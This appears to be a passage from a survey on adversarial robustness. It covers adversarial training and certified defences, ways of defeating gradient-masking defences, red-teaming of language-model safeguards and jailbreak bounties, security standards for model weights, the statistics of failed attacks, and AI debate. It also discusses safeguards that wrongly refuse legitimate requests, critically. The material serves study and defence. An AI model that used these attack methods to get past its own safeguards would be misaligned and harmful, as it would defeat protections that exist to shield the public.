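The search could still miss a much worse change. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies only on gradients would do much better, and compared this class of attackers to the polynomial-time adversaries of cryptography. But cryptographers usually have at least a conditional proof, while the evidence for this conjecture is only that many similar searches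 found nothing better.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly, but only 45.8% when the attacker took 20 steps. With seven steps, an attacker who could see the network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while one who had to prepare the changes on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%.

At this limit, networks trained only against weak, one-step attacks learned to handle those but had no resistance to the strong attacker's longer search. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attacker, the networks put every image in the same category, much as some language models trained against a trader gave every claim a probability of 0.5.

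### Attacks that failed and attacks that cannot succeed

The 45.8% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the worst allowed changes, because a better search might fool it more often. A lower limit requires certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a particular image alters the network's answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding noise. Their classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks an ordinary network to classify them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the ordinary network answers "cat" on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then the combined classifier still answers "cat" after any change whose length is less than

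R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certificate covers every change shorter than 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the worst network for the defender among all those that label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". This network divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length d, it still labels a share Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the noisy copies "cat". That share exceeds one half when d is less than 1.28σ, and every other such network does at least as well.

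The true p is unknown, so the classifier has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty. More noise can extend the certificate to larger changes, but it makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, one version classified 67% of unaltered images correctly and had correct answers certified against changes of length up to 0.5 on 49% of images. The best version for changes of length up to 3 classified 44% of unaltered images correctly and had certified correct answers on 12%.

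These lengths are small. A change of length 1 can alter only about 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input by 8/255 each. Altering all of them by that much gives a length of about 12, far more than any of these certificates covers.

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress on the standard CIFAR-10 test. It runs a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack on each network and also records any stronger result that somebody has found. These were some of its figures in April 2026:

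| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A certified network | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The leading network, published in 2024, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It resists attacks far better than the networks of 2017, but attackers can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the photos with changes that people barely notice. The leading network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, falls from 75.22% accuracy to 42.66% under attack.

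The certified network scores much lower, but we know its true score much more precisely. Its developers proved that it withstands every allowed change on 32.24% of the photos, so its true score lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. The leader's true score could be anywhere below 73.71%.

### Defences that only block the search

A developer can make an attack fail by depriving it of useful gradients. Suppose a defence preprocesses each photo with a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no gradient to follow, even though changes that fool the network still exist.

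Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around this. The attacker runs the clean-up step to get the network's output, but calculates the gradient as if the step had returned the photo unchanged. This is nearly true, since a clean-up step has to leave the photo recognizable, and the approximate gradient is good enough to guide the search. If a defence alters photos at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

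Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Their designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers who could see the whole network, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of the seven, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the other. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences also included. Mądry and colleagues' method, one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

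Some of these failures were detectable in advance. An attacker with more access or more freedom should never do worse than one with less. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none, or if an attacker who may change the photo without limit still can't fool the network, the search is faulty. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is incomplete, so a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

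The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. One network on RobustBench has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an attack that uses the approximate gradient reduces this to 73.10%, which puts the network in second place. Another network's accuracy falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker prepares the input changes on the network from which it was built. *RobustBench* explains that the leaderboard invites attacks designed for particular defences because developers could otherwise adapt their networks to AutoAttack. Testers of deployed AI safeguards need attacks designed for those safeguards for the same reason.

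### Changes outside the class

A network can be robust to every change in S and still fail on a harmless change outside S. For example, adversarial training with the usual S doesn't include small camera tilts or bright specks. Tilting the camera by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than the limit of 8/255, though the picture still shows the same cat. A single bright speck also exceeds the limit.

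Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network kept an accuracy of at least 89% against all their attacks at that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. It kept good accuracy when they limited the total length of the change instead. So robustness sometimes carries over to other kinds of change, but the training objective gives no reason to expect it. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on changes with a per-pixel limit gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

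*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool that measures changes to an image in three ways: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the overall change, and the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The paper applies the tool to ten RobustBench networks that had been ranked by the first measure alone, and reports that using all three exposes worst-case failures that a single measure misses.

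### Small changes that alter the truth

S can also be too large. The objective scores the network against the original label y, which makes sense only if no allowed change alters what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this condition on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

Their program took a test digit and searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then made the test digit as close to that image as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results without being told the original labels. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

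Tramèr and colleagues then showed the images to a certified network. Its developers had proved that it gives the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

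The proof is correct. It guarantees that the network will keep answering "3", even if the attacker has turned the 3 into a 5. A network that answered "5" after the change would be right, but the objective would count its answer as a successful attack.

Undefended networks made this mistake less often. On images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to withstand changes of that size never did. Networks trained to withstand larger changes generally did worse. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

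A smaller limit would exclude more of these cases, but it would also exclude more of the harmless changes that a network ought to ignore. Replacing the strawberry in a photo with something else can be as small a change, in total length, as adding faint noise to the whole photo. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no easy distance measure avoids this problem. If a measure always put images of the same thing closer together than images of different things, we could classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled one. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as the original classification problem.

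For photos, the usual limit of 8/255 is more cautious. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 misled people about CIFAR-10 photos, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. These cases suggest that 8/255 rarely alters what a photo shows, though they don't prove that it never does.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered photos. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

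A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a label and one strong feature are each +1 or −1, and they match 90% of the time. There are also 100 faint features, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. Each faint feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.6. The attacker can turn each 0.3 into −0.3, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time, but cannot change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 90% of the time with or without the attacker, so making the classifier resistant lowers its ordinary accuracy by almost ten points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a similar trade-off exists in a fairly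 simple setting.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is sometimes avoidable. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They studied a remedy called robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra data and the robust model then trains on it. They proved that in linear regression without noise, this improves robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it improved both.

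RobustBench's table understates how much accuracy on unattacked images is lost through adversarial training. Its leader reaches 93.68% and the ordinary network in the same table reaches 94.78%, but the leader is much larger and had far more training data. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was known, the average loss under the usual per-pixel limits was about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255. These averages include many older networks, so they overstate the loss from the best current methods.

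### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The faint features in the example do predict the label as long as nobody interferes, so a classifier that uses them is not making a mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples arise largely because classifiers use patterns like these, which predict a photo's category well but which people can't see and small changes can reverse.

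To test this, they slightly changed a photo of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled the photo "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to any person. They trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly when the false labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. If the small changes had merely exploited accidental flaws in the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. In a harder version, every dog was labeled a cat, every cat was labeled as another fixed category, and so on, so anything visible in the photos would lead the network to the wrong answer. It still got 43.7% right. The same theory helps explain why changes designed for one network often fool another, since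 networks trained on similar photos are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

Later work has qualified this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist.

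If they are even partly right, a network's failure under attack is poor evidence about its skill on ordinary photos, because it may have learned exactly what its training rewarded. The attack shows that the network relies on different evidence than people do. This matters a great deal if someone has a reason to tamper with the photos, and much less otherwise.

### A filter for injuries in stories

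With text, it is much harder to say which changes an attacker may make. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, avoided the question by allowing any text. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which should never involve an injury to a character. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury. The attacker won by finding a sentence that involved an injury but that the classifier accepted.

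Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

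After each round they trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find one new failure.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the attackers' work, but a determined person could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour. The remaining failures were often less blatant. The worst failure in a sample from the original classifier had a character point out that an injured hand was "your only one", while the worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics from the contractors', they found that the classifier also missed more direct injuries.

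Ordinary testing would have revealed almost none of this. On about 100,000 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the injurious ones. Accuracy on ordinary stories did not fall, whereas it had for the image networks. Both classifiers were very cautious and rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, because the system could propose another sentence when one was rejected.

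Even when attacks become hard to find, adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place.

### Attacks on general-purpose language models

Redwood's attackers at least had a fairly clear goal. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what made the problem manageable for images is missing for general-purpose language models. Developers want these models to avoid "harmful" answers, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

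The set of allowed attacks is equally unclear. An attacker may send any text, hold a long conversation, or retrain the model if its weights are public. Retraining would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, since anyone can make their own copy less accurate. It can be a serious attack on a language model, because the attacker wants the dangerous information and doesn't care whether the model still works well otherwise. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied learns nothing new when it complies, but a definition that counts every harmful output as a win for the attacker would include this case.

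Searching for attacks is also harder, because a program can change a pixel slightly in the direction of a gradient but can't change a word by a small amount. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, often by giving the model a persona or using social tricks over several messages. Without a reliable automatic attacker, developers can't approximate the maximum in Mądry and colleagues' objective. They mostly train against attacks that have already worked, which is more like training a Go program against an earlier attacker.

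Measuring the results is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous, and an attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. A developer could even build the judge into the defence and block every answer it flags as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score regardless of what the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score unless the test measured usefulness as well. When a company updates its model without announcing it, other researchers can't check whether an earlier attack failed because of a better defence or because they were testing a different system.

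Some researchers think parts of the problem are easier for language models than for image classifiers, because a language model may only need to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances, while an image classifier has to give each answer in the right circumstances. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this view but are pessimistic about progress without clearer definitions. They recommend that researchers focus scientific work on narrow problems with exact rules and judge demonstrations of real-world harm separately, by whether the danger is clear and immediate.

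## Red-teaming standards for AI safeguards

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will refuse every dangerous request, so companies now base the decision to release one partly on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past the model's safeguards before real attackers do. A standard that requires a model to resist a class of attackers has to define which attackers count and how hard they may try. Computer security has had such standards for decades.

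### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product, attacks it, and works out what each successful attack would require. The testing manual, Common Criteria (2022), lists five factors:

1. The time an attacker needs to find the weakness and exploit it.
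2. The technical expertise the attack takes.
3. How much the attacker has to know about the product's design.
4. The window of opportunity, meaning how much access to the product the attack needs.
5. The equipment.

An attacker can often trade one factor for another, for instance by hiring an expert to save time, so the tester uses the lowest-scoring combination that works. The example tables in the 2017 edition give 4 points for up to a month's work, 6 for an expert, 3 for restricted design information, 1 for easy access and 0 for ordinary equipment. An attack that needs all five gets 14 points. Attacks below 10 points require only a "basic" attacker, 10 to 13 an "enhanced-basic" attacker, 14 to 19 a "moderate" attacker, and 20 to 24 a "high" attacker.

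A product must resist moderate attackers to earn the second-highest grade, so the 14-point attack would make it fail. The next grade down requires resistance only to enhanced-basic attackers, so a product with the same weakness could pass, and the laboratory would report the weakness as a "residual vulnerability". The adversary class is therefore every attack up to a certain score, and the product passes if the testers find no working attack in that class.

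At the top grades, testers get the design documents and the source code or its hardware equivalent, which most real attackers would lack. With the source code, a tester can find in a week what might take an outsider a year. Guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also covers tests on sample products whose secrets the testers already know. The reasoning is similar to that of cryptographers, who learned to assume that adversaries have generous access after weaker assumptions failed.

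The scores are conventions, and the manual states that its example values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also treats an attacker's motivation as too hard to convert into a probability of attack, so a grade describes how hard an attack would be, not how likely it is.

### Ranking attackers instead

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and a billion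 dollars.

A laboratory can test a smart card against a moderate attacker, but nobody can realistically test a data centre against the attack that level 5 is meant to resist, which would involve a thousand spies working for several years. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Whether that security would thwart one is a judgement about a list of protections. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the levels to research secrets, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its framework describes what protection a secret would probably need against a given attacker, without requiring anyone to provide it.

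### What the AI documents require

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend five steps to developers who want to prevent misuse. A developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind.
2. List the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering it or assessing it.
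4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether all this justifies the claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

The developer still chooses which attackers its safeguards must resist. A company could follow all these steps and still set itself an easy requirement, though it would have to put that requirement in writing. The US standards agency NIST took a similar approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse of advanced models. That guidance is also voluntary.

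The EU's requirements are more detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it must still comply with the Act.

The Code requires a developer to protect its model's weights from theft by, among others, outside groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and major attack infrastructure already in place. This is almost exactly RAND's level 3. The Code gives no such figures for people who misuse the model through its ordinary interface. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and testers to be at least as good at drawing out a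 model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios.

| | Common Criteria, second-highest grade | EU Code, misuse | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Moderate", by score | Those in the developer's risk scenarios | Those the developer names |
| Testers' access | Design documents and source code | As appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and its internal values | No fixed rule |
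| Effort | Enough to cover attacks up to the grade | At least 20 working days for most tests | No fixed amount |
| To pass | No working attack below "high" | Risk acceptable, with a safety margin | A justified claim that the safeguards suffice |
| Testers | A laboratory | The developer and usually independent outsiders | The developer, with third parties |
| After failure | No certificate at that grade | No release until the risk is acceptable | No fixed consequence |

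The Code lets a developer skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified testers. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 working days. These provisions matter because the company that pays for a test has an interest in the result.

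Companies' own policies combine a test with a promise about what happens if a model fails it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had crossed a dangerous capability threshold only after adding stronger safeguards. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that made them much more dangerous than other available tools would. This standard covers the attacker, the access, the effort and the gain, but all in terms that need interpretation.

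Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that if one developer slows down and the others don't, less responsible developers may take the lead. The rewrite replaced many firm commitments with goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on. The version in effect from July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review.

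OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a high level of dangerous capability. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a review of the whole safety argument before such a release, and refers to RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. Neither policy specifies how many hours a safeguard must withstand attack.

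Anthropic's argument about competitors may be right, but if a company may release a model even after a red team beats its safeguard, the test informs the release decision and no longer settles it. RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce their security standards, and found that an effective regime rests on clear requirements, capable institutions, verification and enforcement. Most AI standards have requirements and some verification. The EU Code has the clearest rule about failure, since its signatories agree to withhold, restrict or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable. However, the developer itself decides whether the risks are unacceptable and reports its decision to the regulator.

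### Hours of attack

Several developers and institutes have published red-teaming results measured in hours of work. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that screen users' questions to a model and the model's answers. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent roughly 3,000 combined hours trying and did not find one.

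That version of the filters also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions from a more permissive version. It withstood these attempts for several days, but after about 3,700 hours of work by 339 people, four participants had answers to all eight, one of them using a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a newer system. Testers had made 198,000 attempts to break it in about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

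The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. By then, the institute had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

These hours aren't interchangeable, because the institute's testers are specialists, while anyone could join Anthropic's public test. The Common Criteria score expertise separately from time for this reason. Total hours also don't show how the work was divided. The 183 participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each. The ten professionals in the EU Code, working full time for four months, would put in about 6,400 hours, so each would have about 640 hours to learn how the system behaves. We couldn't learn how those ten would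 do from a test in which 400 people spent 6,400 hours in total.

### Three divided by n

If nobody succeeds in n attempts, how high could the true success rate be? Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with what happened, so the 95% upper bound is the p for which

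(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failed attempts, the success rate is probably below 0.3%. By the same calculation, if successes arrive at a constant rate and none arrives in 3,000 hours, the rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours.

Even where the bound holds, it is not very reassuring for a popular product, because a 0.3% success rate would still allow 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. The bound's assumptions are also badly wrong for red-teaming.

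Attackers in a team share ideas, so their attempts tend to fail together. Suppose ten teams make 100 attempts each, every attempt fails, and each team only tries variations on one idea that either works or doesn't. That amounts to ten independent attempts, so the exact 95% upper bound on the share of ideas that work is 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent attempts would give. Real teams fall somewhere in between, but when every attempt fails, the results can't show where, so the testers have to judge this from how the attempts were made.

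A larger error occurs when attackers learn from each other. Suppose a model has one weakness that works every time for anyone who knows it, and one attempt in 10,000 finds it. A red team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 90% chance of missing it. If it does, its upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate will be correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. After release, the public makes 100,000 attempts, and somebody almost certainly finds the weakness and posts it online. Everyone who copies it then succeeds. The red team's bound still holds for independent attempts, but most later attackers use the posted method.

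Testers also choose what to try, so their attempts aren't a random sample. A thousand failed attempts are better evidence than the bound suggests if the testers understand the defence and aim at its weak points, but much worse if they copy jailbreaks from an old list, because the developer may have trained the model on that list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated most of twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of the twelve.

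To meet a requirement that no attacker in a class succeeds, a safeguard must withstand the best attacker in that class, but the 3/n bound applies only to the average success rate of the attempts the testers happened to make. Adversarial training tries to address the same difficulty by searching for the worst allowed change to an input.

### From effort to risk

A definition based on adversaries fits safeguards against misuse better than it fits most of the systems discussed so far. A forecaster who loses to a clever trader may still be good at forecasting, and KataGo is an excellent Go program even though the ring trick can beat it. But a safeguard exists only to stop attackers, so it has failed at its whole job when one of them gets a working recipe for a weapon. Measuring whether attackers succeed is therefore nearly the same as measuring what people care about. The two differ mainly when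 an attacker gets an answer that is wrong or freely available elsewhere.

Delaying attackers is also valuable, even if they eventually get past every safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a companion to the institute's principles, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate to model how many would-be attackers that much effort would deter.

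Suppose 1,000 people a year want dangerous instructions, and half of those still trying give up after every ten hours of work. If a jailbreak takes ten hours, 500 of them succeed. If it takes 50 hours, about 31 do, and if it takes 100 hours, about one does. Raising the time from 50 hours to 100 would prevent about 30 successes a year, which might well justify the cost of a better filter.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed rate at which people give up. Developers can measure how long a jailbreak takes their testers, but they have very little data on how persistent would-be terrorists are. A few determined people could also account for most of the danger. If ten of the 1,000 would never give up, a 100-hour safeguard would leave about 11 attackers instead of one.

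### How quickly the figures date

The Common Criteria manual assumes that finding a weakness yields a script, meaning step-by-step instructions for repeating the attack on another copy of the product. A universal jailbreak is such a script. Published hours measure how long the first one took to write, and the next attacker may need only minutes to use it. If someone posts the 100-hour jailbreak online, nearly all of the 1,000 people in the example can use it.

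Developers of hosted models can block a jailbreak once they notice it, which makers of smart cards often can't do with an attack on their cards. The harm a jailbreak does to society therefore depends as much on how soon the developer notices it as on how long attackers took to find it. This doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public, because its users can remove the safeguards by further training and the developer can't take back the copies. The EU Code reflects this difference by requiring safeguards to suit the way a developer releases its model.

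Better tools also make new attacks easier. If a new program lets a merely proficient person carry out in a day the 14-point attack that needed an expert and a month, the attack's score falls to 7, and the unchanged product would now fail at every grade. The Common Criteria manual tells testers who are combining certified products to re-examine old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. AI systems are such a technology, and anyone who can run one can use it to look for jailbreaks in another.

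Nasr and colleagues object altogether to measuring a defence by the effort needed to break it. They give their attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence provides no real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. They are right about the kind of claim cryptographers make, since breaking a good cipher would take more computing than anyone has, but few developers of language models make that claim. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to break is still worth having against non-experts, provided that experts who break it tell the developer and not the public, as bounties pay them to do.

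Developers usually deal with outdated figures by repeating the tests. Under the EU Code, they must update their reports at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it. They must also update a report whenever they have reason to think that its case for safety no longer holds. The Code's safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model and for attackers who get around the safeguards. Developers choose the size of the margin, but there is no good method for doing so. In the UK institute's comparison, the time needed for a jailbreak rose about fortyfold between two models six months apart. That change favoured the defender, but a margin of 20% or even 100% is small compared with a change of that size.

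### A safeguard that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request will withstand any amount of red-teaming, so a standard for safeguards has to require usefulness separately, as cryptographers do for encryption. That requirement is harder to specify for safeguards than for encryption, because a language model has no single correct output and even a good safeguard will sometimes refuse a legitimate question.

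A developer can nearly always make a safeguard last more hours under red-teaming by having it refuse more requests, so a result in hours means little without a rate of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's filters that withstood 3,000 hours did so partly by refusing harmless requests. For the updated version, the company measured an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on real traffic. For the system it described in January 2026, it put the rate of wrongful refusals at about 0.05%.

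On a service with 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals, and 0.05% means 5,000. If only a hundred of those requests come from people with dangerous intentions, almost everyone the filter stops is innocent. Many of them will be biologists, doctors and security researchers, whose questions look most like an attacker's. Because most people never ask about viruses, a filter could refuse half of all legitimate virology questions and still have a low overall refusal rate.

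The EU Code's preamble encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine, but neither the Code nor the UK institute's five steps set a limit on wrongful refusals. A separate limit for each profession or subject would be more informative than one overall figure, but someone would have to collect legitimate questions in each subject and decide which of them a safe model should answer.

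Developers can also limit access to people they have vetted, a safeguard listed in the EU Code. A virologist who has proved her identity could then use a version with looser filters, while anonymous users get the strict one. This makes refusals less of a hindrance to legitimate users without making the strict filter any easier to beat, but attackers can now try to steal or borrow a virologist's account. A red team that tests only the strict version would miss that attack.

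## Debate between AI systems before a limited judge

People often want AI systems to answer questions whose answers no person can check directly, such as whether a million-line program has a security flaw. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system attack the answer while a person judges the exchange. Under this proposal, an answer is good if an equally able opponent can't refute it before a weaker judge.

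A debate has three stages:

1. Two AI systems, whom researchers usually call Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The debate is zero-sum, so Bob gains if the judge picks him over Alice, and he sees all of her statements. Alice and Bob are usually copies of one model that learns by debating itself, so the adversary class is roughly everything as capable as the system that gave the answer. After training, a user can take Alice's answer without holding a debate.

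Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but a beginner can count the score at the end of a single game.

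### A debate that narrows to one number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. She then has to split that range, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
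|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 87 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 93 to 99 | 2 | 1 |
| 93 to 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and whether 93 is prime. Since 93 is 3 × 31, Alice loses. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 rounds, although there are far too many numbers to test one by one. If Alice gives true counts throughout, Bob has no false half to pick, and he loses.

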